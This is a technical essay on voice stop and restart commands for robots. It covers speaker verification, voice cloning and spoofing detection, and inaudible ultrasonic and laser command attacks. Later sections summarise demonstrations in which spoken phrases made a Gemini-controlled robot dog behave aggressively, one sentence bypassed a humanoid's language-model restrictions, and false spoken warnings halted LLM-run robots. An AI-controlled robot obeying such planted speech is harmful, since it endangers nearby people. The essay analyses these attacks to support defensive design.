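Voices also change over time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues against treating a voice as a unique imprint like a fingerprint, partly because verification scores vary with how much the speaker has aged between recordings. Over a few years the effect seems small, and minor compared with that of screaming. In the same compilation, gaps of one to five years gave average errors of 17.6% to 18.0%, against 16.8% for the reference with no set gap.

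### Acted fear and real fear

Researchers cannot ethically endanger people to record how they shout at a runaway robot, so they use substitutes. To produce Lombard speech, for example, they play noise through headphones while the speaker reads aloud. The recordings used by *AVSRBench* (2026) were made with noise at 80 dB, but *ProLombard* (2026) describes the speech changes in this widely used collection as relatively mild.

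Acted emotions have other weaknesses. Tuttösí and colleagues have not yet checked whether listeners hear the emotions the actors intended, and their annotators found sobbing sadness easy to confuse with joy and anger. The Finnish speakers shouted prepared sentences, about three seconds long, into a good microphone in a room without echoes. A person in danger may be out of breath, and their voice may crack or cut off before they finish the command.

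Actors are trained to stay intelligible, so the word-recognition results are probably optimistic. The speaker-verification results could err either way, because actors may exaggerate fear but can't easily fake losing control of their voices. Designers therefore can't infer much about a real emergency from the exact error rates. It is much better established that a mismatch between enrolment and test speech harms speaker verification, since the effect appears with shouting, whispering and acted emotion alike. *Voice Conversion for Lombard Speaking Style* cites evidence that human listeners, too, are unreliable at grouping recordings by speaker when the recordings include different emotions or whispering.

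### What helps

The simplest way to improve speaker verification of shouted commands is to have users enrol with a shout. In the 2023 study, this would lower the equal error rate from 21.8% to 9.9%. The robot could store a normal and a shouted profile for each user and use the better score, although every extra profile gives a stranger another chance to match. The gain may be smaller for real fear. For the actors expressing fear, enrolling and testing with the same emotion lowered the error only from 25.6% to 19.1%.

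If users won't shout at their robot on the first day, software could correct for shouting instead. López-Espejo and colleagues noticed that shouting shifts different people's profiles in a similar way, so they estimated the shift and subtracted it. With normal enrolment, this reduced the error from 21.8% to 17.7%. The software must first detect shouting, which is fairly easy. A simple detector by Prieto and colleagues was right 98% of the time.

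Training on more varied speech is the more general solution, and it can help with both speaker verification and word recognition. Tabatabaee, Liu and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *FT-Boosted SV*, reduced verification errors in classrooms by training further on children's speech. For word recognition, *When AVSR Meets Video Conferencing* (2026) found that models trained partly on Lombard speech were the most robust in video calls, although the simple sentences in the Lombard collection may have helped. However, shouted speech is scarce, and López-Espejo and colleagues had too little of it to train a neural network for their correction.

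A designer could also set a separate threshold for each group of speakers. This works if a group's scores are all somewhat low, but Indian women in the 2022 study had both more false accepts and more false rejects, and moving the threshold would reduce one only by increasing the other. The robot would also have to know, or guess, each speaker's sex and nationality. Setting each person's threshold from their own enrolment recordings avoids the guessing. *Fair-Gate* (2026) instead changes the training and narrows the gap between the sexes at a shared threshold.

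Lowering the threshold for everyone protects users who scream but lets more impostors pass. We can estimate how many pass using the bell-curve assumption. A fraction *x* of a bell curve lies more than *z*(*x*) standard deviations above its average. If the equal error rate is *E* and the designer accepts a false reject rate of *m*, the threshold must lie 2*z*(*E*) − *z*(*m*) standard deviations above the impostors' average. The table shows how many impostors would pass if the verifier rejected only 5% of genuine commands.

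| Enrolment and command | Equal error rate | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | 7.3% | 10% |
| Shouted, shouted | 9.9% | 18% |
| Normal, shouted | 21.8% | 53% |
| Telephone calls, under a second | 28.7% | 70% |

For commands shorter than a second, the check would reject fewer than a third of strangers and would still reject one in twenty genuine commands.

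## Replayed and synthetic voices

The impostors in those tests spoke in their own voices. Someone who plays the robot a recording of an enrolled user, or uses software to imitate that user, is much more likely to pass a speaker check. Spoofing means presenting a recorded, synthetic or otherwise artificial signal as a live human command. A fake "start" is more dangerous than a fake "stop" because it could cause a false restart.

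### Recordings, clones and mimics

Replay is the simplest kind of spoofing. Someone records a real person and plays the recording to the robot's microphone. The voice is authentic, but the recording contains only words the person said.

Speech synthesis in a cloned voice doesn't have this limit, because the software copies the voice from a sample and can then read out any text. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few seconds of speech are enough and that listeners can no longer tell the best synthetic speech from real speech. Voice conversion starts from another person's speech instead of text. It keeps the words and makes the voice sound like the target's.

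A person imitating the user's voice live, or a television that happens to play the command word, can have a similar effect on a robot.

| Sound | Comes from a loudspeaker | Can say any words | Resembles the enrolled user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the user | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cloned voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Converted voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human mimic | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Television | Yes | No | Only by chance |

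Software that can recognise a loudspeaker might also prevent some false stops caused by a television. Television sound isn't spoofing, since nobody is trying to pass it off as a command, but it reaches the microphone through a loudspeaker, as a replay does. The software is no help against a mimic, who speaks live.

A keyword spotter that accepts any speaker will respond to any recording of the keyword, or to a passer-by who shouts it, so an attacker doesn't need to clone a voice.

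Cloning matters when the robot also uses speaker verification, because a good clone produces nearly the same voice profile as the enrolled user. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard verifier that had an equal error rate of 5% when the impostors were other real people. Its error rates were much higher with cloned and converted voices. The test was demanding because the people who made the fakes had tuned them against similar verifiers.

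A robot can guard against replay by asking the user to repeat a random phrase, which an old recording is unlikely to contain. This does not protect against a cloned voice, which can say the phrase as easily as the user can. It is also suitable only for a restart, since nobody should have to repeat a phrase to stop a moving robot.

### How spoofing detectors work

A spoofing detector is a model that distinguishes live speech from replayed or synthesised speech. Like a keyword spotter, it compares a score with a threshold.

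The detector checks for three kinds of traces. Synthesis software can leave small irregularities that a human throat would not produce. A loudspeaker reproduces some pitches more strongly than others. A replay may also contain echoes from two rooms, the one where the voice was recorded and the one where the robot stands.

Most current detectors start with a large model that has learned general features of speech from thousands of hours of recordings. Engineers then train it further on examples labelled as genuine or fake. They don't specify which traces to look for, so the model learns whatever separates the two groups in those examples.

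Detectors do worse with synthesis methods and loudspeakers that were absent from training, because each synthesis program leaves different irregularities and each loudspeaker distorts sound differently. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played the same sentence through two loudspeakers and found different losses at high frequencies, especially above 4,000 hertz. A detector trained to recognise one of these patterns may miss the other.

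A detector can also learn irrelevant differences between genuine and fake recordings, such as the different background noise in some older collections. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* that detectors trained on such collections treated poor sound quality as a sign of fakery. These detectors classed everything recorded through a microphone in their tests as fake, including human speech. On a robot, such a detector would reject genuine commands from across a noisy room.

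The robot's own software could cause the same error. Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that speech compression that uses neural networks leaves traces in genuine speech resembling those left by synthesis, and they suggest that neural speech enhancement might too. A robot that cleans up a shout before checking it may therefore make the shout look synthetic.

### The ASVspoof challenges

Researchers mostly compare spoofing detectors through ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that began in 2015. The organisers release labelled recordings for training, and teams then score new recordings without knowing which are fake.

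The 2017 competition was about replay. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that its collection contained more than 18,000 English recordings. The 2019 competition covered both synthetic speech and replay, but the organisers simulated the replays with software that calculated the effects of rooms and loudspeakers. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) explains that simulation let them control each factor separately. Simulation also let them produce a lot of data. *Replay Spoofing Countermeasure Using Autoencoder and Siamese Network on ASVspoof 2019 Challenge* (2019) reports that the replay test alone had 137,457 recordings.

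Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2019*, report that systems from all 62 teams beat the organisers' two reference detectors on simulated replays, often by a wide margin. When the researchers tried real replays, the results were substantially worse, most likely because the real recordings contained background noise.

The next competition tested this weakness directly. Under its evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), teams trained their detectors on simulated replays and were then tested mostly on real ones. The results paper, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), reports a lowest equal error rate of 1.32% for synthetic and converted speech sent over telephone lines, and describes replay as harder. A later account, *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), explains that even the supposedly live speech in the replay test was played through a high-quality loudspeaker. The detectors therefore did not have to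 distinguish a person speaking from a loudspeaker, as a household robot must, but only a good loudspeaker from a replay.

ASVspoof 5, the latest competition in the series, has no replay task. It covers synthetic and converted speech that reaches the detector as a file or over a telephone line, without passing through the air. The recordings come from almost 2,000 volunteers who recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. The main test had about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fakes made with 16 methods that did not appear in training. Seven of these methods added a distortion designed to mislead the detector, the speaker verifier or both.

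Fifty-three teams entered the competition. Detectors built on large pretrained speech models did much better than those trained only on the competition's own data. For the detectors trained only on that data, the hardest fakes to detect came from an old program that joins snippets of real speech, and fakes from some modern cloning programs were among the easiest. A detector that catches the latest clones may therefore miss fakes made with an older technique.

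After the competition, Wang and colleagues invited five teams to test their detectors on other collections. These were the five best teams that had used outside data, and four of them accepted. The table gives the range of their equal error rates.

| Recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| 2015 competition | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| 2019 competition, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3% to 26.6% |
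| 2021 competition, telephone lines | 13.1% to 25.6% |
| 2021 competition, compressed speech | 10.6% to 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9% to 14.7% |

The detectors had three to six times the error rate on most of the other collections, even though some of those fakes were ten years old. The age of a fake evidently matters less than whether the detector was trained on similar ones. More training data does not fully solve the problem. The researchers trained another detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof collections and tested it on 14 sets of recordings. No combination gave acceptable results on all 14.

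As with speaker verification, a low equal error rate doesn't guarantee good results at the single threshold a product uses. The detector that best separated real from fake speech in the open part of the competition was useless at the threshold the organisers had set in advance, because it effectively gave every recording the same answer. A simple rescaling of its scores fixed most of the problem, but a manufacturer has to know about the problem to apply the fix.

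Error rates on ASVspoof 5 have since fallen further. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own detector, lists four competing commercial products with equal error rates of 0.38% to 0.79% on recordings from the ASVspoof 5 competition. It reports a rate for the vendor's detector that is less than one-eighteenth of the lowest rate achieved in the competition. The figures for the four other products come from a ranking whose operators do not document which recordings they used, so the comparison is approximate.

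Averages like these can hide large differences between kinds of fake. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5 overall, but the rate ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on how the fakes were made. On a collection of celebrity voices, its error rate was 0.03%.

Another competition, planned for 2026, relies even less on studio recordings. In *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Wu (2025) asks teams to use everyday recordings both to make synthetic speech and to build speaker verifiers that resist it.

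It is uncertain how well any of this work applies to a voice stop. Audiobook recordings contain no screams, so a frightened shout may resemble neither the genuine nor the fake examples. The recordings are also much longer than a single word. The organisers' reference detectors for ASVspoof 5 take in four seconds of sound, about ten times the length of "stop".

### Cloned speech in a room

A fake command for a robot normally has to travel from a loudspeaker, across the room and into the robot's microphone. This makes the fake harder to detect for detectors trained on digital files, even though it then has traces of both synthesis and replay.

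Müller and colleagues re-recorded human and synthetic speech in six languages using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. With the best of their training choices, a detector had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recordings. It still accepted about 98% of the human speech, but the share of synthetic speech it caught fell from 91% to 55%.

Adding noise to the original files had little effect, so noise was not the main cause. The researchers conclude that playing and re-recording the speech removes the fine traces of synthesis that the detector relied on. Retraining the detector with simulated echoes raised the share of synthetic speech it caught to 68% and cut its equal error rate to 11.0%. The echoes were simulated from measurements of the same set-ups used in the test, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would probably benefit less.

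This test counts re-recorded human speech as genuine because the researchers wanted to know whether software had produced the words. For a robot, a recording of the owner saying "start" is as much a spoof as a cloned voice saying it. A detector could score perfectly on this test and still accept every such recording.

*EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) uses a definition that suits a robot better, counting only live human speech as genuine. The collection also includes replayed human speech, synthetic speech and replayed synthetic speech. Detectors trained on older collections correctly classified an average of 59.6% of the replayed recordings. Replayed human speech was particularly hard to detect because it has no traces of synthesis.

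Training on the new collection helped mainly when the synthesis programs and devices were the same as in training. The best of three detectors had an equal error rate of 0.27% in that case, and 11.86% when the programs and devices were new.

He and colleagues reduced the 11.86% to 3.05%. They trained a detector to identify separately whether a human or a machine produced the words and whether the sound came from a loudspeaker. They also gave it extra measurements of the sound that are sensitive to loudspeakers. The improvement carried over poorly to the recordings by Müller and colleagues, where the detector scored 38 for replayed human speech and 40 for replayed synthetic speech on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false alarms.

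The researchers then made a much larger Chinese collection, using 22 synthesis programs and 90 pairs of loudspeakers and recording devices, and trained the detector on part of it. It correctly classified 97% of replayed synthetic recordings when only the synthesis program was new, 83% when only the devices were new, and 74% when both were. Some of the errors might be harmless on a robot, because the detector may have mistaken a replayed clone for a replayed human voice, which the robot should also reject.

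Unfamiliar devices were therefore a bigger problem than unfamiliar synthesis. This gives robot manufacturers a modest advantage over, for example, banks that verify callers by voice, because manufacturers know which microphone the robot has and can train the detector with it. They still can't know which loudspeaker someone will use.

### Guarding the stop and guarding the restart

Whether a detector with a 3% error rate is good enough depends on which command it guards. The scoring rule in ASVspoof 5 can be adapted to show this. If a detector rejects a share *m* of genuine speech and accepts a share *f* of fakes, its cost is

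*βm* + *f*, where *β* = *C*_reject(1 − π) / (*C*_accept π).

*C*_reject is the cost of rejecting a genuine speaker, *C*_accept is the cost of accepting a fake, and π is the share of attempts that are fake. The organisers assumed that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a genuine speaker and that 5% of attempts are fake, so *β* is 1.9.

For a stop command, by contrast, rejecting a genuine command is worse than accepting a fake. Suppose, as in the earlier factory example, that missing a genuine stop is 1,000 times as bad as stopping falsely. If 5% of stop commands are still fake, *β* is 19,000. A detector with both error rates at 3% then has a cost of about 570, compared with 1 for using no detector and obeying every fake. To be worth using, the detector would have to reject fewer than one genuine command in 19,000. No published result comes near that, and the limit would be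 even stricter if fake stops were rarer than 5%.

For a restart, rejecting a genuine user only means that someone has to walk to the robot, while accepting a fake could injure someone. If accepting a fake counts as 1,000 times worse, *β* is 0.019 and the detector's cost is about 0.031. Refusing all spoken restarts has a cost of 0.019, so it is the better choice on these assumptions. A stricter threshold might make the detector better, and it would be better if fewer than about 3% of restart attempts were fake. Nobody has measured how often people try to restart robots with fake voices, but using a restart button makes that estimate unnecessary.

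The calculation also covers only a single attempt. If 3.05% of fakes pass and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 23 attempts succeeds is slightly over 50%. Repeated attempts with the same recording are probably not independent, because a detector that rejects a recording once will tend to reject it again. Still, any robot that accepts spoken restarts should stop accepting them after a few failed attempts.

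### Broadcasts and robots misled by speech

In the best-known public cases, broadcast voices triggered smart speakers without any attempt to imitate anyone. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a child's request to Alexa for a dollhouse, and viewers reported that their Amazon devices had reacted. That April, an actor in a Burger King advert deliberately asked Google's assistant about the Whopper, and Google's speakers in viewers' homes began describing the burger. Within hours, Google stopped the advert from triggering its speakers, but it could do so only after the advert had aired.

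A broadcast "stop" would mainly cause false stops in robots. It could halt every robot of the same model whose owner was watching, perhaps thousands at once. The risk of a false restart depends on the restart word. The UR3e arm described earlier resumes when someone says "okay", a word used in almost every television programme.

Researchers have also changed robots' behaviour by speaking to them. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, describes a demonstration at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026. The BT6 team used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, controlled by Google's Gemini Robotics models. The models took in phrases spoken near the robot and used them to choose its actions, which could make it behave more aggressively. The team did not have to break into the controller or alter the robot's built-in software.

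BT6 distinguishes three types of failure, all relevant to a voice stop. The robot may move in a way that contradicts its task or safety rules. It may take commands from an outsider instead of the operator, which could cause a false restart. It may also ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands because of what it heard earlier, which would cause a blocked stop if the stop command also went through the model. Antipov's report gives no success rates, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

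Attackers have also used speech to take over Unitree's humanoid robots. In the summary of their conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu and two colleagues state that a single sentence, spoken or typed, bypassed the restrictions on the language model inside the robot and led to full control of its software. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports similar demonstrations at the GEEKCon security competition in Shanghai, where attackers took over robots through voice commands or wireless links and the compromised robots spread the attack to others.

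An attacker with full control of the robot could falsely restart it or block a stop at will. Speaker verification and spoofing detection cannot fully prevent attacks, because the attacker may be an enrolled user speaking live. A separate stop detector would still work if someone had only misled the language model, as in the Black Hat demonstration. After a full takeover, it would help only if it acted on hardware that the robot's main software could not override.

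## Commands that people cannot hear

The commands in those demonstrations were audible, so a bystander could have noticed them. Researchers have also used ultrasound and light to make microphones register commands that nobody in the room can hear. A related technique alters audible sound so that a speech model detects words people don't notice.

### How a microphone registers a silent command

Ultrasound is sound too high-pitched for people to hear. Devices normally filter it out, since speech recognisers don't need it. But microphones and their amplifiers are slightly nonlinear, meaning that their output is not exactly proportional to their input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe this with the equation

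*y* = *ax* + *bx*²,

where *x* is the incoming sound and *y* the electrical output. The squared term creates pitches that were not in the original sound. If *x* contains two tones with frequencies *f*₁ and *f*₂, squaring multiplies them together, which produces a new tone at the difference, *f*₁ − *f*₂. Both original tones can be ultrasonic while the difference falls within the range of speech. Some mixtures of ultrasound therefore leave a signal that resembles a voice.

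The ultrasound produces an apparent voice in the signal before it reaches the filter. The filter then removes the ultrasound but leaves the voice, which the recogniser processes like any other speech.

Some microphones also respond to light of varying brightness as if it were sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found this effect in the small chip-based microphones common in phones and smart speakers, and in one conventional microphone. They say the physics behind it still needs to be better understood.

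An attacker can alter a sound slightly so that it pushes a recogniser's score over the detection threshold while a person still hears only music or conversation. Smart speakers make similar mistakes by accident, as when "a lesson" wakes Alexa, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. The attack needs no flaw in the microphone, and removing ultrasound does not stop it because the altered sound is in the normal hearing range.

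*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual way of sending audio language models commands that people cannot hear requires full access to the model, which companies rarely give. A robot that runs a publicly released model lacks that protection.

### From DolphinAttack to NUIT

DolphinAttack, the best-known ultrasonic demonstration, tested 16 models of phone, watch, tablet, computer, smart speaker and car. Zhang and colleagues tried to wake each voice assistant and to give commands to assistants that were already awake. Only the iPhone 6 Plus carried out no commands, and it woke only when the ultrasound source was 2 centimetres away. The other devices placed calls, opened a website or switched on airplane mode, and an Audi's navigation system also responded.

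Short commands worked better in noise than long ones. In noise as loud as a busy street, an Apple Watch responded to its wake phrase 90% of the time but to "turn on airplane mode" only 30% of the time. A robot's restart command may be a single word, so a noisy room might not protect the robot much.

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports a similar demonstration that succeeded every time on an Android phone 3 metres away and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away.

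In November 2019, Sugawara and colleagues reported that all 17 devices they tested accepted commands carried by a laser beam. Most were smart speakers, but they also tested phones, tablets, a camera and a thermostat. They counted a test as successful only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. In one trial, the beam travelled 75 metres from a bell tower to an office, through a closed double-glazed window.

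SurfingAttack (2020) sent ultrasound through a tabletop instead of the air. It worked on 15 of 17 phones lying on the table. The other two had curved backs, and the researchers concluded that the structure and materials of the phones' bodies probably protected them. The attack did not work on smart speakers standing on the table, so it may also fail on a robot with its microphone high on its body.

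All these demonstrations required somebody to place or aim a device near the target. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, removed this requirement by hiding commands in audio that the victim's own devices play, for example from a website. Sixteen of the 17 devices they tested accepted commands from another device's loudspeaker, with the iPhone 6 Plus again the exception. Ten also accepted commands from their own loudspeakers. As with the Burger King advert, one recording could reach many homes, but the people there would hear nothing unusual.

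### Newer devices

Microphones have remained vulnerable. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent commands through a table to six smartphones and woke their assistants at a median rate of over 89.8%. Unlike SurfingAttack, their method corrects for how solid materials distort ultrasound. Ling and colleagues delivered inaudible speech to current audio language models through three recording devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro.

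The one hardware change this research identifies seems to have made phones more vulnerable. Xia and colleagues found that the iPhone 6 Plus amplifies sound less than the iPhone X, so its amplifier stays close to linear at ordinary sound levels. They suspect Apple switched to a more sensitive amplifier because the older phone picked up users' voices poorly. When they played a command at the volume of a soft voice from half a metre away, the iPhone 6 Plus woke 10% of the time, while two newer iPhones woke every time.

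A robot maker faces the same choice, because a less sensitive microphone resists ultrasound better but may miss a weak call from someone lying injured on the floor.

None of these demonstrations involved a robot. Robots can use the same kinds of microphones and speech models, which is a good reason to suspect they have the same weakness. But the results varied widely even between phones, so a manufacturer would have to test its own robot to know.

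### Distance, obstacles and movement

The table gives the longest distance at which each demonstration worked.

| Demonstration | Route | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DolphinAttack | Ultrasound through air | 1.75 m |
| *Inaudible Voice Commands* | Ultrasound through air | 3 m |
| Sugawara and colleagues | Light | 110 m |
| SurfingAttack | Ultrasound through a table | About 9 m |
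| Xia and colleagues | Ordinary loudspeakers | 4.6 m |
| Ling and colleagues | Ordinary loudspeakers | 4 m |

These distances are the best cases for an attacker. DolphinAttack reached some phones only from a few centimetres away, and SurfingAttack worked across 9 metres of metal sheet but only about half a metre of a fibreboard table. Light commands reached the two most sensitive speakers from 110 metres and may work from farther away, because the test corridor was only that long. For phones and tablets, the maximum range for light was 5 to 20 metres.

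Success can also drop suddenly with distance. One smart speaker recognised 39 of 40 commands sent by light at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

Obstacles can block or weaken inaudible commands. Light needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, although it worked on some microphones behind fabric. Ultrasound fades quickly in air, and furniture or walls weaken it further. A two-layer tablecloth stopped SurfingAttack completely, but a thinner polyester one barely affected it.

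Movement should make an attack with light much harder, because the beam has to stay on a small opening. Sugawara and colleagues expect this to protect phones and watches that people carry around, but they did not test it. Movement should also protect a robot crossing a room. But it gives no protection against a false restart, because a stopped robot is standing still.

### Defences and their error rates

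The most direct defence is to remove ultrasound before it reaches the amplifier. *MetaGuardian* (2025) explains that this is difficult to add later because manufacturers usually seal the microphone and its electronics in one chip, with no access for changes. A robot maker can more easily choose the microphone at the design stage. To block commands sent by light, Sugawara and colleagues suggest an opaque barrier that sound can travel around, but they did not measure how well it would work.

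Software can instead look for traces of the conversion from ultrasound. The squared term in the equation adds distortion that ordinary speech lacks, including very low-pitched energy that rises and falls with the apparent voice. If the device also records the ultrasound, software can check whether the ultrasound's rhythm matches the speech.

In another defence, Liu and colleagues had the phone's loudspeaker continuously play an inaudible signal that makes ultrasonic commands unintelligible to the recogniser. This uses the principle behind altered-audio attacks to protect the device. The table gives the measured results.

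| Defence | Attacks caught or blocked | Genuine commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, traces in the voice | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Low-pitched traces (2018) | 99% | About 3%, estimated |
| Xia and colleagues, match with ultrasound | 200 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues, interfering signal | Over 98% | Not stated |

According to Sugawara and colleagues, the team behind the 2018 detector had extended the range of ultrasonic commands to 7.6 metres. The team reported that 98% of the detector's alarms were correct. The estimate that it rejected 3% of genuine commands is inferred from that figure, assuming that the test contained attacks and genuine commands in proportion to the seven hours of attack recordings and five hours of human speech. Very loud background noise caused more false alarms, which would be a problem in a factory.

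By the formula used earlier for robot trials, seven correct results out of seven are compatible with an error rate of up to 35%. For Xia and colleagues' detector, the upper limits are about 1.5% for missed attacks and 3% for rejected commands. A person spoke the genuine commands 5 centimetres from the phone, so the test provides little evidence of how the detector would handle a shout from across a room.

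A detector may also fail on a new kind of attack, as spoofing detectors do. SurfingAttack's commands did not show the differences that Zhang and colleagues' detector relies on. Software also cannot match speech with ultrasound if the device has already filtered out the ultrasound. Ling and colleagues found that two of their three recording devices, including the iPhone, removed it before software could examine it, but still picked up the inaudible commands.

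A device with several microphones could detect a command sent by a light beam by comparing what each microphone picks up, because a voice reaches all of them while a narrow beam reaches only one. All the devices that Sugawara and colleagues tested had several microphones, yet obeyed a command that reached just one. The researchers did not build or test this comparison, and they warn that shining light on all the microphones at once could defeat it.

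They also suggest using a second kind of sensor to confirm that a live person spoke, but again give no measurements. A robot with a camera might check whether anyone's lips moved. This could make sense for a restart, when the user can stand in front of the robot. For a stop, this check would reject anyone who shouted from behind the robot or wore a mask.

Speaker verification adds little protection, since an inaudible command can carry a cloned voice. Liu and colleagues used cloned voices for this reason.

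None of the measured defences is accurate enough to guard a stop command. On the assumptions used earlier for spoofing, a defence is worthwhile only if it rejects fewer than one genuine stop in 19,000. To show this, a manufacturer would need to test about 57,000 genuine commands without a rejection. Some defences also switch off the microphone when they detect an attack, which would leave the robot unable to hear a real stop command. It is safer to let the robot obey a suspicious "stop" and record the event.

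### Why silence matters most for a restart

An inaudible "stop" usually causes only a false stop, but a false restart is more dangerous when the command is inaudible. A person with a hand in the machine has a moment to pull back if they hear a fake "start", but if they can't hear it, their first warning is the machine moving. In a test by Ling and colleagues, 32 people aged 21 to 63 did no better than chance at telling recordings with a hidden command from recordings of background sound alone. Xia and colleagues note that some younger people can hear near-ultrasound, but a child who noticed a faint whine would have no reason to connect it with the robot.

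People also can't tell afterwards why the robot moved. The log may show an ordinary "start" command, as if a colleague had given it, or people may blame a software fault. They may then go back to work beside the robot while the attacker can still restart it. Even the original recording may not reveal the attack if the microphone's electronics removed the ultrasound.

The robot could provide the missing warning by sounding a tone and waiting a few seconds before it moves. This would work whether the command arrived as speech, ultrasound or light, as long as no voice command could turn the warning off. However, it would not help someone who was trapped.

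A physical control offers stronger protection, as Sugawara and colleagues found when they examined cars linked to voice assistants. Voice commands could unlock a Tesla but could not start it without its key nearby. They could also unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine cut out as soon as someone shifted out of Park.

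## Whether only authorised voices should be able to stop a robot

If restarting the robot requires a physical control, like the Tesla's key, a designer can decide separately who may stop it. Some researchers want a robot to obey "stop" only from enrolled speakers. This would block many strangers and some recordings, but a frightened person's command would have to pass speaker recognition, one of the least reliable parts of the system, before the motors stopped.

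### The case for checking the speaker

The argument for using speaker verification is that it prevents false stops, which do harm. Without it, anyone within earshot can stop the robot, and so can a recording.

SRI's *Automatic Speaker Recognition for Authenticating Users in the Internet of Things* proposes "command authentication", in which a device identifies the speaker and checks their authority with every command. Zhong, Tian and colleagues apply the idea to a powered wheelchair in *Design and Implementation of A Voice Controlled Indoor Autonomous Robot Kit*. The user enrols by talking to a chatbot for about ten minutes. The chair then checks the voice in each one-second clip, and even "stop" has to pass this check before a speech recogniser and a language model process it. The system handled about 92% of 120 test commands correctly, but the researchers do not report separately how often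 it missed "stop".

In *Do Looks Matter?* (2025), a study of robotic guide dogs, some blind and low-vision people suggested that the robot should respond only to its owner, and perhaps to a partner or relative. Without such a restriction, a passer-by who shouts "stop" at a child could halt the robot halfway across a road.

Anyone can stop an unprotected robot by voice. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot run by four AI models and added false spoken warnings. The most effective warnings stopped the robot 67.6% of the time on average. A red emergency-stop button also works for anyone by design, and the ANSI Blog, from the American National Standards Institute, stresses quick access. A voice stop differs mainly in its reach, because a single broadcast can halt thousands of robots.

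Whether false stops do harm depends on how the robot stops. A humanoid may fall if a stop cuts its power, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one that stops by standing still and keeping its balance. Making the stop safer reduces the harm from every false stop, including those that enrolled users cause.

The weakest premise in the case for authorised voices is that verification prevents false stops. An owner who tells the dog to stop will pass the check, and so will a good clone of the owner's voice. Telling an AI model to obey only registered voices is not enough either. When Steinberg and Gal tried this, the average false-stop rate fell only from 67.6% to 57.8%, and two of the four models stopped more often than before. The models received speech as text, so they had no voice to check. Labelling the text as coming from an unknown speaker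 clearly helped only one of the four. Telling the models to distrust all audio cut false stops to 11.7%, but each model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the voice before the text reaches the model.

A separate verifier can check whether a speaker is authorised, but a single word gives it little speech to analyse. Trusov, Turuta and Uzlov, in *Evaluation of Resemblyzer Ability to Authenticate the Person by Short Audio Records*, argue that machines such as industrial robots should respond only to authorised people, but their small test counts against this for a stop command. A man and a woman each recorded 17 one-word commands, including "stop", and the software compared each command with a longer recording of the same person. None of the 34 commands scored as a clear match, and nine scored as failures. When the man said "Ginger, listen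 to me" before each command, 16 of 17 matched. But "Ginger, listen to me, stop" took him 2.8 seconds to say, and a robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 2.8 metres in that time.

### What a check saves and what it costs

The earlier factory example, with 200 false stops and two emergencies a year, can show whether a speaker check is worthwhile. Without the check, the factory loses 200 units a year to false stops and 100 to missed emergencies.

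The table adds a check based on the 2023 verifier and keeps the earlier bell-curve assumption. All users have enrolled in a calm voice. The designer sets the threshold so that the check rejects 5% of either their calm commands or their shouted ones. The calculation assumes that sounds causing false stops pass the check as often as strangers' voices do. Figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Speaker check | False stops a year | Cost if enrolled users call calmly | Cost if enrolled users shout | Cost if strangers call |
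|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Threshold set on calm commands | 20 | 220 | 850 | 1,820 |
| Threshold set on shouted commands | 110 | 210 | 300 | 1,090 |

Checking the speaker's voice before stopping the robot lowers the yearly cost if everyone who might call out has enrolled and stays calm. If enrolled people shout, the check does not lower the cost and may raise it. If people who have not enrolled call out, the yearly cost is about four to six times as high as it would be without the check. These figures make the check look better than it is, because the verifier's error rates come from whole sentences rather than a single word.

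The check looks better if, as in the earlier calculation, each false stop also makes people more likely to switch the voice stop off. The penalty for a false stop is then about 2.9 units instead of one, and a check set on shouted commands would be worthwhile as long as strangers gave fewer than about a fifth of the emergency commands. A closed factory with a small, trained staff might meet that condition, but a home with visitors probably would not. In either place, making a halt easier to end would reduce the annoyance without rejecting anyone's command.

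### The case for letting anyone stop it

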